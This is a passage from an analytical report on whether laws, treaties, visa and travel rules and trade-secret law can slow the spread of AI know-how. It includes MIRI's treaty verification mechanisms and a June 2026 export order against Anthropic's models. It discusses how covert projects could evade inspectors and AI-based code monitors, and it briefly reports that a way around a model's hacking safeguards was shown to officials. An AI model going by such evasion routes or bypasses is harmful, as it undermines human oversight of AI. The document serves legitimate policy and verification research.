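China's government has fewer legal obstacles, because Chinese courts don't strike down export controls for violating free speech. It publishes a catalogue of technologies that companies, whether private or state-owned, may not export or may export only with a license. The controls cover transfers through trade, investment and technical cooperation. In 2020 the government added several kinds of AI technology, including algorithms that recommend content to people based on their data. This gave it a say in any sale of TikTok's American business, because the Chinese company ByteDance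 owned the app's algorithm.

China has allowed its companies to publish some of the most useful AI research, including DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1, though its government could probably have prevented this. Legal power is therefore a poor guide to what a government will do, since officials may decide that openness helps their own industry more than it helps rivals.

No country can directly silence researchers in another, which limits what even a perfectly enforced ban could achieve. In the earlier example of ten groups that would each need ten years on average, one of them finds the method after about a year. Suppose whoever finds it publishes it. If six of the groups were American and a new law silenced them completely, one of the other four would find the method after about two and a half years. If only two were American, the law would delay publication by three months.

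## Could an international ban on AI research be checked?

A treaty could reach researchers whom one country's laws cannot, but governments would sign it only if they could tell whether their rivals were obeying. The most detailed proposal is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which drafts a treaty against building AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty would limit chips and forbid research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would last until someone knows how to build such systems safely, which could take decades.

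### What the treaty would forbid

The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek needed for R1. A run of between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data center. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. A cluster of that size would take about two years to complete a run at the 10^24 limit.

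Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think chip limits would fail without such restrictions. As methods improved, governments would have to keep lowering the limit, from 16 chips to less than one within three years if efficiency tripled each year. A single breakthrough can also bring years of progress with little warning, as the transformer did, and someone might find an approach that needs far fewer chips than today's methods.

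The treaty would therefore cover better methods for training general-purpose models and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. It would also cover ways of training a model across many small, scattered clusters, because these would help people avoid the inspectors. Researchers could still work on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery and climate modeling.

An international technical body would decide which research is "restricted" and which is "controlled". Under the treaty, nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish restricted research, but some sensitive work could continue as controlled research, under monitoring. In an emergency the body's director could change these classifications immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if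 both agreed.

Each country would enforce the ban through its own laws, which in the United States would mean overcoming the constitutional obstacles that Mark and Scher describe.

### How visible is AI research?

A ban is easier to check if only a limited number of people could break it in a way that matters. Scher and colleagues roughly estimated that number for several groups.

| Group | Approximate number |
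|---|---|
| People critical to building the most advanced models | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

They estimated the number of company staff by adding up the contributors listed for six major models, including 470 for GPT-5 and 199 for DeepSeek-V3. The total was 2,708, which they raised to about 5,000 because some companies don't publish such lists.

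Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the number of researchers who matter. Interviewing that many people is practical, since 150 inspectors conducting 200 interviews each a year could speak to 30,000 researchers annually. But inspectors would have to know in advance who might make the next important discovery.

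Small experiments are much harder to monitor than people. Scher cites an earlier MIRI study that found about half of the new methods behind two leading models took less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. The treaty would let people legally own such a cluster without monitoring, since it is half the limit.

Full-scale tests of an idea are easier to notice than small experiments. Engineers report that many methods work well in small experiments but fail in large ones, so a violator would probably need a large cluster eventually. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centers with around 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about data centers with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

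A cluster of 1,000 chips could do a lot of forbidden work. At the chip speeds Scher and colleagues assume, it could complete a training run at the treaty's limit in about 12 days and match the total computation used for R1 in about seven weeks.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance or making violations harder. Eight deal with covert projects, twelve with declared organizations, five with the use of known chips, and three with keeping dangerous models and knowledge from spreading.

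Scher relies most on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to find covert projects. The treaty would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, and governments could also pay them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a large project than a small one, because more people know about it.

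Inspectors could follow up a tip by searching the suspected site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member country can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No country has yet used this power. The MIRI treaty would make countries open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council had agreed unanimously. As written, this rule would let the United States or China block a search of its own territory. Other countries could still respond to credible evidence of cheating with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes, but without a search they might not have that evidence.

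Scher also suggests research into better lie detectors for interviews, but notes that scientists have not established that current ones are reliable. Suppose that 300 of the 30,000 researchers were cheating, and a test flagged 80% of them along with 10% of the honest ones. Only 240 of the 3,210 people flagged would be cheating. Investigators could use such a test to decide where to look next, but not to justify punishing anyone.

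Declared organizations would include companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which could keep offering their existing models. Scher's first choice for monitoring them is an AI program that reads all their code and reports only possible violations to inspectors, which would protect the companies' other secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the program saw all the code and that nobody had fooled it. They could also station auditors inside a company, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. These measures would work well against employees who drift into forbidden work, but less well against a company with a secret second laboratory.

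The most promising check on known chips would be to review the code of large training runs for unfamiliar methods. Someone who had secretly developed a method on a few chips would probably want to use it in a big data center. Inspectors would have a list of approved methods, and any other method would be evidence of illegal research, even if they never found the laboratory. They would have more trouble noticing improvements to the training data. The check would also fail if the violator had a large data center that inspectors didn't know about.

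Governments could limit the spread of dangerous models by stopping companies from building AI systems that can do AI research. Scher suggests, for example, limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data. Companies could also protect their existing methods better. Scher expects this would delay violators at first but would not reveal whether they were making progress on their own.

Governments could start whistleblower programs and interviews quickly, but most of the chip checks need much more research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) drew on 18 expert interviews and found limited clarity about how to combine such checks so that they cover one another's weaknesses. The 28 partial checks are therefore still some way from being a working system.

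### How much research would continue?

Scher guesses that a ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. He reasons that most people and companies obey the law, that investors would leave, and that the work would become shameful. He calls the estimate informal and speculative, and gives no data to calculate it from.

*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on how societies restrain technology, describes some loose parallels. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research into geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, though it isn't explicitly illegal. Regulators have also nearly eliminated trials in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. But AI offers much larger profits and military advantages, so more people would have a reason to break the rules.

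It matters whether a ban leaves 1% or 10% of the research effort in place. If progress is proportional to effort, an efficiency gain that once took a year would take ten years at 10% of the old effort and a century at 1%. But progress may fall more slowly than effort, because researchers in a crowded field often duplicate each other's work. If it is proportional to the square root of effort, the same gain would take about three years at 10% and ten years at 1%. The people who carried on would also be those least afraid of the law, perhaps because a government was protecting them.

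### The hardest cases

Scher considers secret data centers the most difficult problem, and governments are the most likely to have them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly continued its weapons program for two decades. According to *Restricting dangerous research*, a review of past bans, the program had tens of thousands of workers and dozens of facilities. The treaty had no inspection system, so the case shows the danger of relying on promises but doesn't prove that inspections would fail. But an AI project could be far smaller, and only its chips and data centers would have a notable physical footprint.

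The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about a different agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains the group's July 2026 proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly without a full halt. Companies could add computing power, but governments would tightly limit progress in methods. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, report that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with legal projects.

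MIRI's treaty would lack that safeguard. If all the legal projects stood still, a covert project with a small fraction of the world's chips could slowly overtake them, provided it stayed secret long enough.

A small group with a new approach might escape nearly every check. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would fail if a method that needs very little computing power succeeded. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, an online discussion, one participant says that such leaps have been rare and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. This is some reassurance, but a ban would give researchers who wanted to continue illegally a strong reason to choose approaches that need few chips, since these would be the easiest to hide.

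A ban would be harder to enforce once AI models could replace skilled researchers, because a violator would need only a model and some chips, and inspectors would have hardly anyone to interview. Scher sees one advantage in that people have fewer moral and legal objections to monitoring an AI system closely than to monitoring a scientist. Inspectors could screen everything that models write in declared data centers. But a model needs relatively few chips to run, so inspectors would have to cover almost every cluster to be confident of catching violations. They also could not recall open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

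The timing of a treaty therefore matters. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not clear that existing models could advance AI research much, which made monitoring easier. By June 2026, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty took effect.

Delaying research could also make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. The research organization Forethought, in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, warns that if countries pause research on AI methods while adding more chips, AI could advance much faster once someone breaks the agreement. MIRI's treaty would let the council limit chip production, which would reduce this danger, but countries would keep the chips they already had.

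### Objections and replies

The treaty would subject thousands of innocent scientists to interviews and monitoring. Scher acknowledges that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He and his colleagues propose narrow legal powers and international oversight. They argue that the present race threatens freedom more, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That argument is weak for anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon, since the surveillance would begin immediately.

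The ban's boundaries would be as hard to draw as those of a national secrecy law. A list of approved training methods would partly solve this, because inspectors could check methods against the list without predicting where a new idea might lead. But developers could not use any new method in a medium-sized training run until officials approved it, even if it made models safer.

Some critics object to the whole aim. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, called the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* an extreme proposal to "effectively outlaw promising AI progress". Scher and colleagues start from that book's warning. They reply that people could keep using current models and developing specialized ones, including for medicine and self-driving cars. Patients and scientists would still lose whatever better general-purpose models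 might have given them. Scher and colleagues accept that loss because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable, but someone who thought the risk was tiny might not.

Others share the fear of superintelligence but think a ban could make things worse. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, an online essay about the book's proposal, suggests that it could let a secret project win or hinder safety research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* favors making research public under an American–Chinese agreement, so that people could learn which methods are dangerous and stop using them. Publication would help violators as well as safety researchers. One participant in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* says that Plan A heavily limits progress in methods because methods spread to covert projects and computing power does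 not.

Politics may be the largest obstacle. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and that a halt would mean the United States giving up its lead. They suggest beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, hoping that leaders will accept stricter rules as they come to understand the danger. Nuclear treaties have often taken years to come into force, and *Restricting dangerous research* warns that an AI treaty could be obsolete by then. Once MIRI's treaty took effect, countries would have 120 days to gather their large clusters into declared facilities, but a government planning to cheat could begin hiding chips during negotiations.

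## Do nationality, visa and travel rules keep expertise in place?

Governments have more control over who crosses their borders than over what foreign scientists study in their own countries. They can bar foreigners from sensitive work, refuse them entry, or stop their own experts from leaving. These measures only make sense if experts have important knowledge that a rival couldn't get from documents alone.

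### What bomb designers had to learn again

The best-known evidence that people matter comes from nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that bomb design depends on tacit know-how as well as physics. If every designer retired without training a successor, a country that wanted the bomb again would have to repeat much of the work of inventing it.

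They compared the countries that had built one. The dates here come from their essay as reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

| Country | Program began | First test | Help from earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed stolen design |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked on the American bomb |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known design help |
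| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Some Soviet training and data |

The Soviet team tried to copy the stolen design, but still had to redo the calculations and experiments. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and they helped write a manual from memory, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium. The British explosive charges also shrank unevenly during casting, and the gaps had to be filled with adhesive tape.

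Britain took longer than the Soviet Union to build an atomic bomb, even though it had experienced people and the Soviet Union had only documents. Stalin gave his project top priority, while the British team struggled to get skilled staff released from other work. Each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, and add that most countries moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs faster than the United States did.

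Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory, is a better test because it could use the country's existing nuclear material. It also had Los Alamos's written secrets, Dennis notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, but its first two bombs failed in 1953. Its designers had chosen unfamiliar materials and techniques, however, so they weren't simply failing to follow instructions. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit know-how probably won't stop a weapons program but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, which makes it a barrier in the sense used here.

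### How much of this applies to AI?

AI developers can get more out of a document than bomb designers could, because they don't have to cast explosives or handle plutonium. A correct training program does the same calculations on similar chips in any country. If a small experiment fails, developers can repeat it within days.

Experience matters more when experiments are expensive. Suppose a company has twenty promising tricks, only one of which works at large scale, and can afford two large tests a month. It will need about five months on average to find the right one. If it hires someone who can narrow the list to four, it will need a little over one month, even if the new employee brings no documents.

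Companies can also develop this experience themselves. Dennis reports that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. AI researchers seem to learn faster. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston (2025) traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had ever held a position at an American institution. American visa rules could have done little to keep know-how from most of that team.

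Skills also become less scarce as people build them into tools. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands", but now laboratories buy a machine. Revill and Jefferson (2023) describe skills becoming somewhat less scarce in biology, which they attribute particularly to information technology. AI developers can download free software for training large models and ask AI assistants to find their mistakes. But a shortage of skilled people was still holding back Iraq's nuclear bomb programme in 1991, even though the country had bought much of the equipment it needed.

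### Barring foreigners from sensitive work

The deemed export rule is the main American restriction on sharing technology with foreigners inside the country. A company needs a license to show a controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States if it would need one to send the technology to that person's home country. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or permanent residents, so a company no longer needs this license for a Chinese engineer who gets a green card.

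The Commerce Department normally imposes such controls by publishing a regulation. It can act faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which requires licenses immediately, without public comment (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Until 2026 the US government had hardly used these powers on AI models themselves. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it before its main obligations took effect. Even that rule did not cover the methods for training models.

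### The Anthropic order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a license before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that this included its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, published in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

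Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

The letter did not explain the government's concern. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used the same underlying model, but Fable had safeguards to stop ordinary customers from using it for hacking. Someone had reportedly shown officials a way around the safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique made a cyberweapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor, known software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find.

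The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5 only. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to customers around the world the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

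The order was legally unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely was not an export. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked it.

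The order was also hard to apply because it depended on citizenship. An internet company may know a customer's location and credit card number, but neither reveals citizenship. For example, the order covered a French engineer in Boston but not an American in Paris. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. Checking just 100 million of them with a method that was 99% accurate would have misclassified a million people.

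Employers can apply nationality rules to their own staff much more easily, because they already check each person's right to work. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. But Rozenshtein warns that such a rule could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government. If the rule lasted, American companies would find it very hard to recruit the foreign experts they depend on.

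The order restricted the use of two finished models and did not cover research methods. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Anthropic's foreign engineers had to stop discussing how the company trains its models, and they kept the knowledge they already had. The case therefore shows that the government can impose a nationality rule within hours, but it provides no evidence about whether such a rule keeps know-how from spreading. The company restored access to the models for everyone in less than three weeks, so there was too little time to see whether many foreign staff would leave.

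### Keeping foreigners out

Refusing a visa to keep a foreigner from learning in American laboratories also deprives those laboratories of what the foreigner knows. Some US visa rules are specifically meant to limit the spread of technology. In 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" policy, which puts civilian research to military use. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that this could block 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who began American graduate programs in science and engineering each year.

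Other rules affect AI researchers mainly because they are foreign workers. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment, initially for one year, on new H-1B visa applications for skilled workers living abroad. From February 2026 the government also weighted the H-1B lottery in favor of better-paid applicants. A large AI company can afford the payment, and its highly paid recruits would do well in the weighted lottery. A university or a new company might give up on hiring the same person. The payment therefore does little to keep foreigners away from the most valuable secrets, but it makes recruiting harder for other employers.

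The United States relies heavily on researchers who earned their first degrees abroad. The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, by the research group MacroPolo, tracks researchers who publish at the NeurIPS conference. Of the top fifth in 2022, 47% had earned their first degrees in China and 18% in the United States. But 42% worked in the United States, while 28% worked in China, up from 11% in 2019. These figures cover only people who publish, so they probably miss many of those with the most commercially valuable knowledge.

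Fewer AI researchers now seem to be moving to the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving there, including an 80% fall in 2025 alone. If both figures use the same measure, the number had fallen by only about 45% before 2025. Visa policy may be only part of the reason, since other countries offer more AI jobs than they did in 2017.

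Most of the researchers who had already come to the United States were staying. A 2025 study by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were.

### When suspicion drives experts away

The most famous case of a restriction that backfired is Qian Xuesen's. Qian, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the US military during the Second World War. In 1950 the US government accused him of being a communist and revoked his security clearance. When he tried to return to China, officials stopped him and kept him under close watch for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. They deported him in 1955, while the two countries were negotiating over captured Americans.

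Qian went on to lead China's missile program. Dan Kimball, a former Navy secretary who had known him, called the deportation "the stupidest thing this country ever did". The United States had first barred Qian from secret work and then from leaving the country. The American secrets he knew were at least five years old when he arrived in China, but he still knew how to organize a rocket laboratory and train engineers. China also received Soviet missiles and advice in the late 1950s, so it might have succeeded without him, though probably more slowly.

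The China Initiative, which the Department of Justice ran from 2018 to 2022, provides evidence about thousands of scientists rather than a single case. It was meant to catch economic spies, but many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed links to Chinese institutions, and several of those cases collapsed.

For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, and many people who think about leaving never do. But the researchers also traced moves through the addresses on scientists' papers, and found that departures of experienced scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75% after the China Initiative began. About two-thirds of those who left went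 to China. The pandemic and Chinese recruitment programs may explain some of the increase.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, found that ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to start a PhD in the United States between 2016 and 2019, as tensions between the United States and China grew. Those who did come became 4% less likely to stay afterward. Both groups became more likely to choose another English-speaking country. The United States lost these people, but if the goal is to keep expertise away from China, that is better than sending them home.

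Neither study focused on AI researchers, who can earn far more in American industry than most professors do. The Carnegie figures suggest that this higher pay keeps many of them in the country. When the Anthropic order came out, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that it would convince many Chinese-born researchers to go home (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order lasted only three weeks, which was too short to test his prediction.

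### China's limits on leaving

China worries about losing experts too, and has begun to control their travel. In March 2025 its government reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Stricter informal controls began at DeepSeek in early 2026 and then spread to other private companies. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says companies were asking top engineers to hand over their passports. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reported that by May, people doing strategically important AI work at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba needed official approval to go abroad. China had long applied such rules to officials, some academics and executives of state companies.

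Since September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives have also needed approval, even for short trips, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. It is unclear how many families the rules cover. An engineer allowed to attend a conference may be less likely to stay abroad if the rest of the family is in Beijing.

China has also written some exit bans into law. Under rules that took effect on September 15, 2026, officials can stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. People who commit crimes abroad that harm national security can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the government says ordinary travelers have nothing to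 fear. Unlike the informal approval system, which applies to people who have done nothing wrong, the published rules require some kind of offense.

In April, China blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots that had moved to Singapore. China's new investment rules, which took effect in July, also restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

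China's controls are probably strict enough to stop many well-known people from moving. But officials can't restrict people until they know who is important, and by then the most ambitious may have left. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays Bloomberg's warning that the policy could make researchers with global ambitions choose early in their careers between staying and leaving. Chinese researchers in California may also hesitate to go home if they might not be able to leave again. That would hinder China's efforts to recruit them and help the United States keep them.

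Travel rules also don't stop know-how from spreading in other ways. DeepSeek's staff may need permission to travel abroad, but the company has published its training methods and model weights for anyone to download. The rules can still hold back the experience that its papers leave out, though they are too new for anyone to have measured whether they do.

Democracies could not easily copy these travel restrictions. The United States can revoke a passport in exceptional cases, and in 1981 the Supreme Court upheld the revocation of a passport held by a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents. Preventing thousands of law-abiding engineers from travelling abroad would be a very different step. The Australian Institute recommends that Western countries keep their experts through better funding, a sense of civic purpose and carefully designed security rules.

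### Britain's century of exit controls

Britain tried for more than a hundred years to stop skilled workers from taking its industrial know-how abroad. A law passed around 1718 punished anyone who recruited artisans for foreign employers. Workers abroad who ignored an official order to return could lose their property and rights as British subjects. Parliament later raised the penalties and banned the export of many kinds of machines.

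Skilled workers left England anyway. In the 1750s John Holker, an exile from Manchester, recruited some for the French textile industry with the French government's support. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, disguised himself as a farm laborer and sailed for New York without any drawings. In Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown had already bought copies of English spinning machines, but they didn't work properly. Slater rebuilt them from memory, and by the end of 1790 he had a water-powered cotton mill running.

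This is an unusually clear example of the value of tacit know-how, because Brown had the machines but needed someone who understood them. It also shows why exit controls are fragile, since one such person was enough to start the American cotton industry, and Slater could then train others.

Richard Arkwright patented the original machine in 1769, about 21 years before Americans used it successfully. For much of that time Americans were fighting Britain or recovering from the war, and had little money for factories, so the law may not have caused the delay. It probably discouraged some workers from leaving and made others travel secretly, but nobody knows how many would have left without it.

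Parliament repealed the ban on artisans leaving in 1824, after a committee led by the reformer Joseph Hume heard that it was unenforceable. Critics also thought it unfair to deny skilled workers a freedom others had. The ban on exporting many machines lasted until 1843, though the government increasingly granted licenses. By then foreign factories could build much of what they needed, often with help from British workers.

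With passports, airline records and facial recognition, a modern state can watch its borders far better than Georgian Britain could, and it might have stopped Slater from leaving. But Slater had to cross an ocean to pass on what he knew, whereas an AI researcher can explain a training problem over an encrypted call without leaving the country.

### Would a few narrow restrictions work better?

Supporters of restrictions can reply that most of these failures involved overly broad rules. If Aschenbrenner is right that only dozens of people need to know exactly how a breakthrough works, a government or company could control access to that one project without driving out thousands of other people. Even a short delay may be valuable. Dennis argues that the time a weapons program spends acquiring tacit know-how gives other governments time to respond.

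The leak model used earlier gives a rough idea of which restriction is most useful. Suppose that 100 people, 40 of them foreign nationals, know a method that outsiders would need a year on average to discover. Suppose also, to favor a nationality rule, that each foreign national has a 1% chance of leaking it each year, twice the 0.5% chance for a citizen.

| Who may know the method | How long the secret lasts on average |
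|---|---|
| All 100 people | 7 months |
| The 60 citizens | 9 months |
| The 20 people who most need it, 8 of them foreign | 10.5 months |

In this example, limiting the secret to those who need it works better than excluding foreigners, and lets the company keep its best foreign researchers on the project. The company could also vet those 20 people thoroughly, whatever their passports. A vetting officer can directly consider whether a hostile government could easily pressure someone, for example by threatening relatives at home, and can do so for citizens with family abroad too. The company therefore doesn't need a nationality rule to address that risk.

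Broad exclusion also slows a company's own research. If progress is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, a company that lost a third of them would work about 18% more slowly and lose more than nine weeks of progress each year. If some of those researchers joined a rival, the rival would speed up. Woodward and Rogoyski expect controls on AI to be largely ineffective over time because experts move to where pay and computing power are best.

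The case for refusing entry is strongest when officials have evidence about a particular person, such as a current job in a military laboratory. It is much weaker for a student whose only link to such a laboratory is a degree from a university with ties to it. That student can keep learning elsewhere, and American companies lose the chance to hire a graduate who, on past evidence, would probably have stayed in the United States.

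## Do employment contracts and trade-secret law slow the spread of know-how?

A company can limit what rivals learn from hiring its engineers, whatever the engineers' nationality. It can bind staff by contract, sue, or ask the government to prosecute.

| Tool | What it can stop | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement | Employees revealing or using confidential information | As soon as they sign, if they obey |
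| Non-compete clause | Former employees working for a rival | When they leave, often for six months to two years |
| Paid leave ("garden leave") | Employees starting a new job while still on the payroll | When they give notice |
| Civil trade-secret suit | Further use of stolen information, if a court orders it | Weeks to years after the theft |
| Criminal prosecution | More theft by the same person, or by others who fear prison | Usually years after the theft |

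Non-disclosure agreements are cheap and don't keep anyone from changing jobs, but a company rarely finds out when someone breaks one in conversation. These agreements can also hide things the public should know. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms that could strip departing employees of their shares if they refused to promise never to criticize the company. US law protects people who confidentially report a suspected crime to the government, even if they reveal a trade secret, but this protection may not cover reports about an AI system that is dangerous but legal.

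### Where a secret ends and a skill begins

Under US law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can sue someone who improperly acquires, reveals or uses it, but not someone who discovers it independently or works it out by studying a product.

Courts also let people use the general skill and experience they gained in a job, even if their employer paid for it. An engineer who leaves an AI company can't take a file listing the settings of a training run, or recreate the list from memory, but can still use their skill at working out why a run has gone wrong. Trade-secret law therefore gives the least protection to tacit know-how, which is often what a rival most wants from an experienced hire.

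Some knowledge is hard to protect even when it qualifies as a trade secret. A company's record of failed experiments can be a trade secret, but an engineer who knows about a failure and changes jobs can just not suggest repeating it. This saves the new employer months of computing time, and the engineer hasn't copied or said anything that a court could examine.

Some American courts presume that an employee who takes a similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. In 1995 an appeals court relied on this reasoning to uphold an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker for about five months. California rejects the presumption because it would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, on the law firm Beck Reed Riden's blog. An employer there has to show that someone actually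 acquired, disclosed or used the secret.

### California, Britain and China

California has refused to enforce nearly all non-competes since 1872, and most leading American AI companies have their headquarters there. Since 2024 it has also treated those signed in another state or country as void. Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma also ban nearly all non-competes. By contrast, Florida has since 2025 let employers hold well-paid staff to non-competes for up to four years.

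The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a Texas judge struck down the rule before it took effect. The commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025. It can still challenge individual employers' non-competes, but in 2026 a researcher's freedom to change jobs depends mainly on state law.

British courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using non-competes in Britain, typically lasting six months for people working on its Gemini models and up to a year for senior researchers. Some people were paid for months without working. Google said it used non-competes selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair, asking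 how to escape. In November 2025 the British government asked for comments on reforms ranging from a time limit to a ban.

Six months of paid leave can remove much of the value of the specific methods a researcher knows. In the earlier example, where secrets last eight months on average, about 47% of those the researcher knew on the last day of work would still be secret after six months. Leave has much less effect on the researcher's judgment, which may decline slightly from lack of practice.

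Chinese employers have stronger rights than Californian ones to stop former staff from joining competitors. They can bind managers, senior technical staff and others who know secrets to non-compete agreements for up to two years after they leave, but must pay them monthly during that time. Labor ministry guidance from 2025 suggests paying at least 30% of the person's former wage, or 50% if the restriction lasts more than a year.

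### What happened when Michigan allowed non-competes

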